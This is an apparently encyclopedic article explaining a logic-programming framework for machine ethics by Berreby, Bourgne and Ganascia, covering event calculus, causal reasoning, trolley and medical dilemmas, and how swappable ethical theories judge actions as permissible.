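# Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia's declarative modular framework for machine ethics

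## Machine ethics in logic and the design of the framework

Between 2015 and 2018, Fiona Berreby, Gauvain Bourgne and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, computer scientists at the LIP6 laboratory in Paris, wrote a series of logic programs that determine whether an agent's action is permissible under a chosen ethical theory. Their 2017 paper, *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, divides this task into four parts. Two parts determine what happens and what causes what, without using any moral vocabulary. Of the other two, one determines which events are good or bad and the other determines which actions are right. A user can replace one ethical theory with another and run the same scenario again.

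The framework belongs to machine ethics, which Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia call computational ethics. The field studies how to give autonomous agents (robots or software that act without a person approving each step) some capacity to take moral considerations into account. The motive is partly practical, since such agents already take on tasks in health care and transport. It is also philosophical, because a theory has to be made explicit before a computer can run it, and making it explicit tends to expose what the prose version left vague.

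*Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques*, the French journal version of the framework, divides approaches to machine ethics into ascending and descending. An ascending system learns from cases, such as an expert's annotations or the public's answers to MIT's Moral Machine survey, and its designers want it to reproduce the judgements in those cases. Most ascending systems produce no principle that a person could read, although GenEth, a program that learns explicit rules from examples, is an exception. A descending system applies an already stated principle to new situations. The LIP6 programs are descending, and are meant to follow what philosophers recommend, whether or not people behave that way. This requires somebody to translate the philosophy into rules, and Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia admit that their translation is one among many.

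### Two logical tools

The rules are in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver finds the sets of conclusions (answer sets) that a list of rules supports. Here is a program of two lines:

```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X).
bird(tweety).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and `not` stands for negation as failure, which treats a statement as false when the program cannot derive it. The program here cannot derive `penguin(tweety)`, so the solver concludes that Tweety flies, and the only answer set is {bird(tweety), flies(tweety)}. If we add the fact `penguin(tweety)`, the first rule no longer applies and the solver no longer concludes that Tweety flies. A logic is called non-monotonic if a new premise can remove an old conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility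 with Logic Programming*, use the same bird example to explain why they want such a logic for ethics, where we may condemn a theft and then reconsider when we learn the circumstances.

To test whether a set S is an answer set, one first deletes every rule that contains `not B` for some B in S, then removes the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules. S is an answer set if it contains exactly what follows from the rules that are left. A program can have several answer sets, or none. For example, a program with two rules, one placing a man on a bridge if no rock is there and the other placing a rock there if no man is, has two. The LIP6 framework makes little use of this flexibility because its stories are deterministic and produce a single answer set. Berreby and colleagues concede that, with some changes of syntax, the code could run in the older language Prolog. They keep answer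 set programming with later extensions in mind, such as other agents or actions with uncertain effects.

The second tool is the event calculus, a logic for working out what is true at each moment from the events that have happened. Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced it in 1986. Its basic unit is the fluent, a fact about the world that can change over time. Suppose a lamp is off at time 0, and someone switches it on at time 2 and off at time 5. In the LIP6 version, an event takes effect one step later, so the fluent "the lamp is on" holds only at times 3, 4 and 5. A general rule, which again uses negation as failure, carries a fluent forward unless the program can derive that some event ended it, so nobody has to write down that the lamp is still on at time 4.

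### The trolley cases and the 2007 program

The authors built their first model around the trolley problem, a family of dilemmas that goes back to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. They use two versions. In *switch*, a train is heading for five workmen on the track. The agent can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person walking there. In *push*, there is no switch, but an onlooker stands on a bridge above the track. If the agent pushes the onlooker off, the train will kill that person and stop, and the five will live.

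Both acts trade one life for five, yet most people accept the first and reject the second. The doctrine of double effect would explain the difference, since it sometimes permits causing harm as a side effect but never as a means to a good end. The diversion saves the five on the main track whether or not anyone is on the side track, whereas in *push* the onlooker's body saves them.

Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya had already put these cases into a logic program. Pereira and Saptawijaya (2007), in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, coded six trolley dilemmas, with *switch* and *push* among them under the names Bystander and Footbridge. These four rules carry the moral weight:

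```
end(save_men, i_kill(N)) <- human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).
end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) <- redirect_train, kill(N).
intentional_killing <- end(save_men, i_kill(Y)).
falsum <- intentional_killing.
```

The first rule comes from the *push* program and the second from the *switch* program. `ni_kill` means an unintentional killing and `i_kill` an intentional one. `falsum` is a contradiction, so the solver rejects any decision that leads to an intentional killing. A further step compares the remaining decisions by number of deaths. The results agreed with the majority of human judgements. When the programmers put a heavy rock on the footbridge next to the man, the program recommended shoving the rock.

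Berreby and colleagues object that the programmer, rather than the program, decides whether a killing is intentional, by writing `i_kill` in one story and `ni_kill` in the other. The rules contain no account of causation from which the program could derive intent, so it offers no basis for discussing responsibility. Each new dilemma also needs a new program, and two ethical theories cannot be compared.

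Most of this is fair. Pereira and Saptawijaya write that they model each case separately, and one detail in their paper makes the trouble plain. For a variant in which either a man or a rock is on the bridge, they had to replace the rule for preferring one decision to another with a new one that mentions the rock by name. But the critics also maintain that the conditions `human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N)` would fit either story, and that goes too far. A human body that stops the train is exactly the means by which the five survive, so the conditions do pick out *push*. What the program lacks is a general step from "this death was the means" to "this death was intended". The programmers took that step in their heads and recorded the result for trains. (The 2017 paper also misprints the third rule, with the action under evaluation where the original has the goal `save_men`. The objection survives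 the slip.)

Pereira and Saptawijaya later supply such a step in *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*. They test whether a harm is a means by asking what would have happened without it. In their test, an agent acts for a goal G and the act brings about a wrong E. If G would have failed had E not occurred, E was a means to G and the act is impermissible. Otherwise, E was a side effect.

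Their example is a pair of bombing raids. In terror bombing, the raid kills civilians, the deaths terrorise the enemy, and the terror ends the war. In tactical bombing, the raid kills the same number of civilians, but the war ends because the raid destroys a military target. The procedure, which they adapt from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has three steps. The program first finds the action that explains what happened, then forces "civilians killed" to be false while leaving the other rules alone, and finally checks whether the war still ends. The war still ends in the tactical bombing program but not in the terror bombing program, where the chain breaks at the deaths. The test therefore distinguishes the two raids without anyone having to label either killing as intentional.

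This answers the criticism only in substance, since the paper does not cite the LIP6 authors. *Conterfactual in Critical Morality* had already set out the same test in September 2015, two months before the criticism appeared. The test removes the handwritten label, but the programmer still declares which effect is wrong and what the goal is.

The counterfactual test also has a weakness, which Pereira and Saptawijaya's forest-fire example shows. "Without the lightning there would have been no fire" is false if someone was also having a barbecue among the dry leaves. The same problem can arise in the moral cases. If the terror-bombing program includes a second, independent way for the war to end, the war ends with or without the deaths. The test then classifies the killing of civilians as a side effect, although the bombers killed them in order to win. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia had raised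 this kind of problem against counterfactual definitions of cause in 2015, and chose to follow the chain of events that actually took place.

### Four models

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia address the problem of handwritten labels by keeping facts and ethics in separate modules. An agent assesses an action, its own or someone else's, by first simulating it and then passing the result through four models.

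| Model | Input | Contents | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | The actions performed | Initial situation, list of events with their preconditions and effects, event motor | Event trace: which events occur and which fluents hold at each time |
| Causal | Event trace and list of events | Causal motor | Causal trace: what leads to what |
| Good | None named in the definition | Modalities, ethical description of events, one or more theories of the Good | Events rated good or bad |
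| Right | Causal trace, plus the ratings of events if the theory needs them | One or more theories of the Right, plus any duties or aims they require | Actions rated permissible or impermissible under each theory |

A "motor" is a set of general rules that stays the same from story to story. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia use "modality" to mean a right or a value by which events are judged good or bad. The input for the Good is blank because the rules in that model use only the list of events and their effects, so they can rate a kind of event whether or not it occurs in a given simulation.

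In *switch*, the action model represents the agent throwing the switch. The event trace then shows the train moving along the side track, section by section, until it hits the person there. The causal trace links throwing the switch to that collision. None of the rules up to this point refer to harm. Under a rights-based theory of the Good, the collision would be bad because it ends a life, and a theory of the Right would then determine what this means for the agent.

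Berreby and colleagues write the whole framework as a tuple, that is, an ordered list of its parts:

F = ⟨Aᵢ, Cᵢ, Gᵢ, Rᵢ⟩

The letters stand for a particular action model, causal model, model of the Good and model of the Right. Given F and a set Act of performed actions, the permissible ones are

Permissible(F, Act) = {α ∈ Act : Aᵢ, Cᵢ, Gᵢ, Rᵢ ⊨ permissible(α)}

In words, an action α is permissible if the statement `permissible(α)` follows from the four models together. For an answer set program, "follows" means that the statement belongs to every answer set. The formula does not name an ethical theory, which is awkward when the model of the Right contains several theories that disagree. In the French journal version, Berreby and colleagues fix this by defining Admissible(F, j, Ac), where Ac is the set of actions under consideration and j labels the principle used to judge them. The same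 action can then be admissible under one principle and inadmissible under another in a single run.

The modules differ in how freely a user may exchange them. Users are meant to exchange the theories of the Good and of the Right. The causal motor is always necessary, but its wording may change to suit another definition of cause. The 2017 paper treats the event motor as "unique and unvarying", because everything else rests on it. The journal version relaxes this. A planning program could replace the event motor, or a Bayesian process the causal motor, so long as someone can convert the output into the same kind of trace. The fixed part is therefore the shared vocabulary for the occurrence of events, their preconditions and their effects, and a richer vocabulary would mean adapting the other models too. In Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia's examples, running the modules one after another was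 also 8 to 14 times faster than running them as a single program.

A purely deontological theory of the Right does not need a model of the Good, because it judges an action by a duty or prohibition alone. ETHICAA's *Éthique et agents autonomes* (2018), the white paper of the research project behind the framework, gives the example of "never lie", a rule that applies without any ranking of outcomes. A consequentialist theory does need a model of the Good, because it judges actions by the good and bad they produce. Double effect needs models of both the Right and the Good, because it restricts how an agent may bring about a good result and also weighs good effects against bad ones.

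### The papers and the ETHICAA project

The 2015 paper, presented in Fiji that November, covers only the trolley problem and double effect, but it already places an ethical layer on top of a model of the world that contains no ethics. The four-model framework followed in May 2017 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, in São Paulo. It included eight ethical principles and used a medical dilemma instead of the trolley problem. A French version, *Cadre Déclaratif Modulaire pour Représenter et Appliquer des Principes Éthiques* (2017), appeared in Caen in July.

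A year later, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018) gave the framework a more detailed causal model in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*. The model handles plans of several actions and failures to act. It also uses counterfactual questions, such as whether an outcome would still have occurred had the agent acted otherwise, to check causal links that the program has already found. Their long journal article in French, which revises the definitions, also appeared in 2018.

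ETHICAA, short for "Ethics and Autonomous Agents", ran for 55 months from January 2014 with funding from the French National Research Agency (ANR). Grégory Bonnet of the GREYC laboratory in Caen coordinated it, and the partners included LIP6 and the aerospace research centre ONERA. ANR's project description, *Ethics and Autonomous Agents*, lists "hard-wired ethical principles" among the things that most earlier research had offered, which is close to the complaint against the 2007 program. In their white paper, the project's members caution that values and ethical frameworks inside a machine are simplifications, and that in no case will the machine itself be moral. Work on the design continued at LIP6 after the project ended, and Sarmiento and Bourgne (2022) present their ACE framework, short for "Action-Causality-Ethics", as the continuation of these papers.

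## Events and their consequences

Every moral verdict in the framework depends on the action model and the causal model, neither of which contains ethical rules. Under a theory of the Right, an action can be wrong because of a death only if the action model generates that death and the causal model links it to the action.

### The event rules

A programmer describes each event with two lists of fluents: preconditions, which must hold for the event to occur, and effects, which the event makes true or false. In the trolley program, the train must be on a section of track to run along it, and the effect is that the train is on the next section. A crash requires the train and some people to be on the same section. Its effects are that those people are no longer alive and the train is no longer on that section.

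General rules turn these lists into a story. The central ones in the 2017 version by Berreby and colleagues, minus some bookkeeping and with the variable names written out, are:

```
holds(Sim, Fluent, T)  :- initiates(Sim, Event, Fluent, T-1).
holds(Sim, Fluent, T)  :- holds(Sim, Fluent, T-1),
                          not clipped(Sim, Fluent, T-1),
                          not nonInertial(Fluent).
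occurs(Sim, Event, T)  :- possible(Sim, Event, T), auto(Event).
occurs(Sim, Action, T) :- possible(Sim, Action, T),
                          performs(Sim, Agent, Action, T),
                          act(Action).
```

The first two rules are the same as in the lamp example, and "clipped" means that an event has ended the fluent. Non-inertial fluents, such as the train's position, are an exception because they last for only one step unless an event renews them. An event is possible when all its preconditions are met. Automatic events occur whenever they are possible, but actions also require an agent to perform them.

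The variable `Sim`, added in 2017, stands for a simulation. The 2015 program put each available action in a separate answer set, so users could compare two actions only after the solver had finished. With `Sim` as an extra index, one answer set can contain several simulations of the same situation, and a rule can compare them directly.

Unlike the 2017 rules, the 2015 program also limited automatic events to one at a time and used a priority to choose between them when two were possible. Crashing had priority over running, so the train stopped when it hit someone.

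### The *switch* case step by step

In the trolley program of Berreby and colleagues, the train starts on section 0 of the main track and the five workmen are on section 4. The person walking on the side track is on section 3 of that track. An appendix gives the event trace for the agent who throws the switch:

| Time | Position of the train | What occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Main track, section 0 | The agent throws the switch, and the train runs along main section 0 |
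| 1 | Side track, section 0, and main track, section 1 | The train runs along side section 0 |
| 2 | Side track, section 1 | The train runs along side section 1 |
| 3 | Side track, section 2 | The train runs along side section 2 |
| 4 | Side track, section 3 | The train hits and kills the person there |

At time 1 the train is in two places, because throwing the switch and running are both possible at time 0, so both occur and each gives the train a new position. The program removes the copy on the main track by marking its next run as "overtaken", meaning that an event with higher priority was possible at the same time. But the only priority given in the paper puts crashes ahead of running, so the program must have contained another that favours the side track.

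The 2017 rules, as printed, contain no priorities. With the same story, they would produce two copies of the train, one that kills the walker and one that continues and kills the five. To avoid this, the programmer would have to rewrite the story, perhaps so that the switch sets a junction further along the line instead of moving the train. The 2018 version restores priorities.

### What counts as a consequence

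In the 2017 causal model, a fluent is a consequence of an event if the event initiates it and both obtain. An event is a consequence of a fluent if the fluent is one of its preconditions and both obtain. Three rules express this, again with the variable names written out:

```
cons(Sim, Event, T, Fluent) :- occurs(Sim, Event, T),
                               effect(Event, Fluent),
                               holds(Sim, Fluent, T+1).
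cons(Sim, Fluent, T, Event) :- occurs(Sim, Event, T),
                               prec(Fluent, Event),
                               holds(Sim, Fluent, T).
cons(Sim, First, T1, Last)  :- cons(Sim, First, T1, Link),
                               cons(Sim, Link, T2, Last),
                               event(First), event(Last), T2>T1.
```

In *switch*, throwing the switch at time 0 puts the train on side section 0, which gives one link. Being on that section is a precondition for the run at time 1, which gives another. The last rule joins the two, so the run is a consequence of throwing the switch. Applying the rule repeatedly extends the chain to the crash at time 4.

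Berreby and colleagues use a familiar example to show why they trace causes through actual events instead of defining them counterfactually. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy stands by with a rock he would have thrown if she had not. The bottle would have broken anyway, so Suzy's throw is not a cause under a counterfactual definition. Under the consequence rules, her throw is a cause because a chain of actual events connects it to the broken bottle, and no chain starts from Billy because he did nothing.

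Bourgne (2023), in *Éthique et causalité*, formalises a harder version in which Suzy and Billy both throw accurately and Suzy's rock arrives first. A rock hits if someone has thrown it and the bottle is still whole. Suzy's hit has priority over Billy's, so her rock breaks the bottle and his can no longer hit it. Suzy again counts as the cause under the rules, but only because the programmer used the priority to record whose rock was faster.

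The consequence rules, however, require an effect to hold one step after the event and again when the later event occurs, but not in between. Suppose Ann loads a gun, Bob unloads it, Carl loads it again, and it goes off when it falls. "The gun is loaded" is an effect of Ann's action and a precondition of the shot, so the rules make the shot a consequence of Ann's action, even though Bob had unloaded the gun. The rules also do not check whether an event changed anything, so they treat an event whose effect was already true the same as the event that first made it true.

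### Prevention

Throwing the switch kills one person and saves five, but the chain in the last example contains only the death. Saving the five means that a crash did not occur, and a record of actual events has no entry for it. The 2015 paper therefore defines prevention separately. An event E1 prevents an event E2 if three conditions hold:

- E1 ends a fluent that E2 needs, either directly or further back along the chain that would have led to E2.
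- All the other preconditions of E2 hold.
- E2 does not occur.

The program uses hypothetical consequences to follow a chain of events that never happened. These are links that it reads off the lists of preconditions and effects, whether or not the events occur. Throwing the switch ends the fluent "the train is on main section 0", which would have led step by step to "the train is on main section 4", where the five workmen are. The trace therefore records that the switch prevents the crash with the workmen. In *push*, the trace records that the crash with the onlooker prevents the crash with the workmen. The push ends no fluent, so the program does not record it as preventing anything. The rules for double effect use this difference.

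The second condition is meant to stop an agent from getting credit for averting something that was never going to happen. As coded in 2015, it is too strict, because it rules out prevention if any other precondition was missing at any time. If someone pulls a workman off the track just before the train arrives, these rules do not count the rescue as preventing the crash, because the crash also required the train to be on that section of track, and at time 0 it was not there yet.

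The rules printed in the 2017 paper omit prevention, so the causal trace for *switch* would include the walker's death but nothing about the five. Prevention returned in 2018 with a better condition, under which the other preconditions now need to hold together at only one moment after the preventing event, and the rescuer is credited with the prevention.

### Causing, enabling and omitting

The 2017 rules also treat people's choices like any other event. Suppose John tells Pat where Sam is, and Pat harms Sam. Pat's knowledge is an effect of John's action and a precondition of Pat's, so the rules count the harm as a consequence of John's action in the same sense as if John had harmed Sam himself. This made no difference in the 2017 paper because its example has only one agent.

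In 2018, Berreby and colleagues separated the two cases. They use "volition" for an action or an omission, and they classify a causal relation by what stands at the end of the chain:

| | The chain ends in an automatic event | The chain ends in a volition |
|---|---|---|
| It makes the preconditions true | Causes | Enables |
| It removes a precondition | Prevents | Excludes |

John enables Pat's action, and Pat causes the harm. If John had hidden Sam instead, he would have excluded Pat's action. He would also have excluded the corresponding omission, because Pat cannot refrain from an impossible attack.

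Causing is transitive in the framework but enabling is not, so by default the program derives no relation between John's words and Sam's injuries. Legal theorists disagree about such cases. Michael Moore, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré hold that someone who merely enables another person's wrong does not cause the harm, while John Gardner holds that an accomplice does cause it. Users who agree with Gardner can switch on an extra rule, supplied by Berreby and colleagues, that treats enabling someone to cause an event as causing that event.

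An omission occurs when an agent could perform an action but does not. Each omission corresponds to a particular action, so when a bystander watches a child drown, omitting to swim out and omitting to throw a rope are separate events. An omission does not change the world, but for causal purposes its effects are the opposite of the action's, so omitting to turn off a light has the effect that the light is still on.

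The program treats an action as impossible for one step after the agent omits it, so that the same omission does not recur at every step. This fix is rough, because an agent who hesitates for one step cannot perform the action at the next, and the omission can recur at the step after that.

### Tests across alternative scenarios

After the 2018 program finds a causal relation, it builds a tree of simulations in which agents make different choices. It then applies four tests to the volition and its outcome.

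One of the paper's stories shows how the tree works. Paul finds an injured driver after a car crash. He gives first aid, takes the driver to safety and calls for help, and the driver recovers fully. Without first aid, the driver dies. If Paul does everything except call for help, the driver recovers only partly, but Paul can still make the recovery complete by helping with muscle rehabilitation. The last column below applies the four tests to the call for help.

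| Test | Question | Example from the paper | Paul's call and the full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual validity | Would the outcome have failed to occur if only this choice had been different? | A man whom the state refused asylum would not have killed himself had it granted asylum | Yes: without the call, and with no new action in its place, recovery is partial |
| Cruciality | Was this choice the only way to the outcome? | Only a man's doctor could have noticed his drug use and stopped it early | No: rehabilitation also leads to full recovery |
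| Extrinsic necessity | Would the outcome have occurred without this choice, whatever anyone did? | If I had not pocketed the money on the floor, someone else would have | No: without the call or rehabilitation, recovery is partial |
| Elicited necessity | Did this choice make the outcome unavoidable? | A cook lights an oven and leaves, knowing that nobody else can come in to turn it off | Yes: after the call, no later choice stops the recovery |

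Berreby and colleagues suggest that extrinsic necessity tends to reduce an agent's responsibility and that the other three tend to increase it. They do not turn this into a formula, and they give a counterexample in which a mob member who commits a murder is still to blame even if another member would have done it.

The money example does not quite fit the test for necessity. The tree contains every combination of choices, so if the other passers-by are agents, they all leave the money alone in some branch. The owner might get it back in that branch, so the outcome is not necessary. The example passes only if the programmer writes the passers-by as automatic events. The mob example has the same problem, because the test cannot detect that a second person would have chosen to do wrong, even though it can detect that a second car would have hit a pedestrian.

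### Concurrent actions and the NESS test

The 2018 model allows only one volition at a time and leaves overdetermination, where more causes are present than are needed to produce the outcome, to future work. Bourgne, Sarmiento and Ganascia removed the limit on volitions in *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021), whose action model lets several agents act at once. ACE has three layers instead of four models because the theories of the Good and the Right now share an ethical layer. Its causal relations hold between occurrences, which are events paired with their times.

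Concurrency makes overdetermination hard to avoid. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) deals with it by giving ACE a new definition of cause. The definition comes from the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed for injury cases in 1985. A condition is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without it.

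Bourgne gives an example in which three factories each pour 60 litres of waste into a river that becomes toxic above 100 litres. If any one factory had poured nothing, the total would still be 120 litres, so none of them is a cause under a counterfactual test. Each is a cause under Wright's test, because any two are sufficient together but neither is sufficient alone.

In the formal version, an event e at time t is a direct cause of a fluent f being true at a later time u if

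1. f is false at t,
2. the effects of e make f true at t + 1, and
3. f stays true from t + 1 to u.

The first condition excludes events that changed nothing, and the third excludes events whose effects someone later undid, so Ann no longer causes the gunshot. For a condition with alternatives, such as "A, or B and C", the definition includes the causes of each alternative that is actually true. It then traces the chain back through the causes of whatever triggered each automatic event and, as in 2018, stops at an agent's choice.

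Sarmiento and colleagues test this on a scenario with two factories beside a lake that supplies a village with water. One makes loudspeakers and the other life-saving medicines. The loudspeaker factory's wastewater always pollutes the lake, while the medicine factory's does so only because its treatment plant is out of order. Either discharge alone is enough to overwhelm the village waterworks.

Suppose both factories start production at time 0. The discharge follows at time 1, the waterworks fail at time 2, and the village has no water at time 3. Under a counterfactual test, neither launch is a cause, since the other would have done the same damage. Under the new definition, both launches are causes because there are two sufficient sets, one containing the speaker launch and the other containing the medicine launch and the broken treatment plant.

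If the speaker factory starts first, the pollution is already over the threshold by the time the medicine factory's waste arrives, so that discharge does not make "the lake is over the threshold" true. Only the speaker launch is a cause. The 2017 rules would handle the simultaneous case correctly if the programmer wrote the two discharges as separate events. In the staggered case, they would wrongly count the medicine factory as a cause too.

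The definition deliberately leaves out everything else that might affect blame, such as the value of the medicines or the jobs at the speaker factory. Wright argued that courts confuse "a cause" with "the responsible cause", and Sarmiento and colleagues want to use the causal layer to settle only the factual question.

They also prove that their answer set program is sound and complete, meaning that it derives every causal link that satisfies the definition and no others. The proofs cover direct causes, indirect causes and causal links between events, for conditions in a standard form without redundant parts. Berreby and colleagues had offered no such proof for their rules. The case for the definition itself still rests on examples like the factories.

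The new definition's one serious omission is prevention, which Sarmiento and colleagues leave to future work. In *switch*, the five workmen are alive at the start and stay alive, so under the definition the only cause of their being alive is the initial situation, and the agent who threw the switch does not count as having saved them.

### Expected and actual consequences

The most recent work from LIP6, *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026), studies lies, where the speaker's beliefs matter as much as what happens. Its causal rules differ from the earlier ones in that they derive events from a situation and a decision, without numbered time points. The program applies the same rules to the speaker's beliefs to get the expected consequences, and to the true situation to get the actual ones.

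Their example adapts Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. Soldiers interrogate Pablo about his comrade Ramon, who Pablo believes is at his family's house. Pablo says that Ramon is in the cemetery, meaning to mislead them, and by bad luck Ramon is there. Two of the rules, slightly shortened, are:

```
check(X,Y,L,Z) :- credible(at(Z,L),X), utter(Y,X,inform(at(Z,L))).
kill(X,Y,Z)    :- at(Z,L), check(X,Y,L,Z).
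```

If Y tells X that Z is at place L and X finds this credible, X checks L and kills Z if Z is there. If Pablo's beliefs were correct, the soldiers would search an empty cemetery and then harm him for lying. In the actual situation, they find Ramon there and kill him. The earlier models could not represent this difference because each contains a single version of the facts.

But the new model also loses a distinction from the 2018 paper. Pablo, the soldiers and Ramon stand in the same relation as John, Pat and Sam, so in the 2018 paper's terms Pablo's words would only enable the killing. Icard and colleagues evaluate one person's decisions at a time and treat everyone else's actions as part of the environment's reaction. The soldiers' choice to kill Ramon is therefore an event like any other, and it counts among the consequences of Pablo's words.

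## Interchangeable theories of the good and the right

A causal trace lists what an action leads to. To judge the action, the program also needs a rating of those events and a principle that turns ratings into permissions. A user of the framework chooses the two separately.

### Rating events by rights or by values

Berreby and colleagues offer two theories of the Good, which a user can run separately or together. The first follows what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights", on which the good to be maximised is that nobody's rights are violated. (Nozick described this view in order to reject it.) With the variable names written out, its rules are:

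```
bad(Event, People, Right)  :- effect(Event, involves(People)),
                              effect(Event, neg(Right)),
                              right(Right).
good(Event, People, Right) :- effect(Event, involves(People)),
                              not effect(Event, neg(Right)),
                              right(Right).
```

`People` is the number of people involved. An event that involves people is bad in relation to a right if it negates the right, and good in relation to it otherwise. The rule for good events uses negation as failure, so no such event can be neutral. Berreby and colleagues intend this and call it a principle of excluded middle.

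Counting an action as good in relation to every right it doesn't violate has an odd result when a program contains several rights. Suppose the programmer lists life and property, with equal weight. Stealing someone's wallet is bad in relation to property but good in relation to life, so its total value is zero. If the programmer adds an equally weighted right to privacy, which the theft doesn't violate, the theft becomes a net good, and so does a murder that violates only the right to life.

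The second theory is based on values, such as honesty or helpfulness. An event is good in relation to a value if it displays that value, bad if it displays the opposite, and neither otherwise. The programmer states which events display which values.

Either theory can then supply a number for each event:

weight(E) = Σ (n × g × m) over its good ratings − Σ (n × g × m) over its bad ratings

Here n is the number of people affected, g is the weight of their group and m is the weight of the modality. Group weights can be set so that saving children counts for more than saving adults, and modality weights so that the right to life counts for more than the right to property. The weight of an action is the sum of the weights of all its consequences, direct and indirect. Berreby and colleagues present the formula as a first attempt. They suggest that a richer version could link the two kinds of weight,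 since autonomy might matter more for adults and safety more for children.

### Seven principles

The 2017 model of the Right contains five consequentialist principles, two purely deontological ones, and the doctrine of double effect, which combines both kinds of ethics. Each states when an action is impermissible, and the program permits any action it cannot show to be impermissible.

| Principle | An action is impermissible if |
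|---|---|
| No purely detrimental actions | it has a bad consequence and no good one |
| Least bad consequence | its worst consequence is worse than the worst consequence of another available action |
| Benefits versus costs | its total weight is negative |
| Act utilitarianism | another available action has a greater total weight |
| Rule utilitarianism | it falls under a rule whose instances have a negative total weight |
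| Code of conduct | it causes a killing |
| Kant's formula of the end in itself | it causes an event that involves people and is not the action's aim |

Three of them, slightly shortened, look like this in code:

```
imp(benCosts, Action) :- weightAct(Action, N), N < 0.
imp(actUti, Action)   :- weightAct(Action, N1),
                         weightAct(Other, N2), N1 < N2.
imp(kant, Action)     :- cons(Sim, Action, T, Event),
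                         effect(Event, involves(People)),
                         not aim(Action, Event).
```

The first two rules use the same totals, but one compares an action's total with zero and the other with the totals of the alternatives. The third uses a list of aims that the programmer writes, rather than weights.

The principle of least bad consequence comes from decision-making under uncertainty, where a cautious agent assumes that each option will turn out as badly as it can. In this framework each action has only one outcome, so the rule compares actions by the worst single event within each outcome. The result therefore depends on how the programmer divides the outcome into events.

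### The medical dilemma

In an example from Berreby and colleagues, a doctor has three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease and simulates giving each one to 100 patients. In the French conference version, they call this a toy example, meant only to show how much ethical verdicts can differ and not to be realistic.

| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Killed | 20 | 25 | 30 |
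| Unchanged | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| Score under helpfulness | −5 | +5 | +20 |
| Score under the right to life | +60 | +50 | +40 |

Thirty of Gamma's cures depend on organs from the thirty patients it kills, which matters for the doctrine of double effect but not for the seven principles here.

In the first run, the doctor's only value is helpfulness. Curing a patient displays helpfulness, killing one displays its opposite, and leaving one unchanged displays neither. All weights are 1, so the score is the number of patients cured minus the number killed, and under act utilitarianism the doctor should choose Gamma.

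In the second run, the only modality is the right to life, which killing negates. The programmer has written "no change" as an event that involves the patients but does not negate their right to life, so the rights rule rates it as good. Alpha gets 15 for its cures and 65 for the patients it leaves ill, and loses 20 for the deaths, for a score of 60. Every survivor adds one and every death subtracts one, so the score is 100 minus twice the number of deaths, however many patients are cured. Act utilitarianism now picks Alpha, which kills the fewest patients and also cures the fewest. A sugar pill that changed nothing would score +100 and beat a drug that cured 99 patients and killed one.

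These are the treatments that each principle permits:

| Principle | Under helpfulness | Under the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| No purely detrimental actions | All three | All three |
| Least bad consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits versus costs | Beta and Gamma | All three |
| Act utilitarianism | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism | All three | All three |
| Code of conduct | None | None |
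| Kant's formula | None | None |

Only two rows change with the theory of the Good. The last two rows could not have changed, because those principles do not use the ratings. Rule utilitarianism permits all three treatments because the programmer put them under one rule, "uncertain cures", whose total is +20 in the first run and +150 in the second.

The framework's code of conduct is stricter than the codes it is modelled on. Berreby and colleagues compare it to the World Medical Association's Declaration of Geneva, in which doctors promise the utmost respect for human life. As coded, the framework's rule would forbid a treatment that saved 99 patients and killed one.

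### Hard cases for the rules

The coded rule forbids any effect on a person that is not the aim of the action, which is much broader than Kant's ban on treating people merely as means. For example, a harmless treatment might cure 99 patients and leave one as ill as before. The doctor's aim is to cure, but "no change" is an event that involves the last patient, and it is not the aim. The rule therefore makes the treatment impermissible, even though nobody has used that patient as a means.

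The rule is also too lenient. It permits a poisoning if the poisoner's stated aim is the victim's death. The code equates aiming at an effect on a person with treating that person as an end, but a murderer can do the first without doing the second.

The problem with the program's rule utilitarianism is that it adds up the scores of whichever actions are available, whereas the philosophical theory concerns what would happen if people generally followed a rule. Under helpfulness, a fourth uncertain cure with a score of −25 would bring the total to −5 and make all four treatments impermissible, including Gamma. The 2017 code also stores each score without the name of its action, so it counts a score shared by two actions only once. If two treatments each scored −10 and a third scored +15, the program would get a total of +5 instead of −5 and permit all three.

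Berreby and colleagues divide their principles into those that judge an action on its own and those that compare it with the alternatives. They say that the comparative principles (least bad consequence, act utilitarianism and rule utilitarianism) yield a unique permissible action, but this is wrong when actions tie. A treatment that cured 40 patients and killed 20 would score +20 under helpfulness, the same as Gamma, and the act-utilitarian rule would permit both because neither scores lower. The claim is also wrong for rule utilitarianism, which permits all three treatments in both of their tables. They partly concede this when they add that all or none of the actions under a rule are permissible.

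In 2018, Berreby and colleagues replaced the claim with a better one. A principle that selects the best options always permits at least one action, or several if they tie, whereas one that sets a fixed standard can reject every option, as the ban on killing does here. Rule utilitarianism compares actions, because its total includes the alternatives, but it judges that total by a fixed standard. Berreby and colleagues also define one principle as more demanding than another if, in every situation, the second permits every action that the first permits. Benefits versus costs is more demanding than the ban on purely detrimental actions, because an action with only bad consequences has a negative total if all the weights are positive.

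### The 2018 revision and the second example

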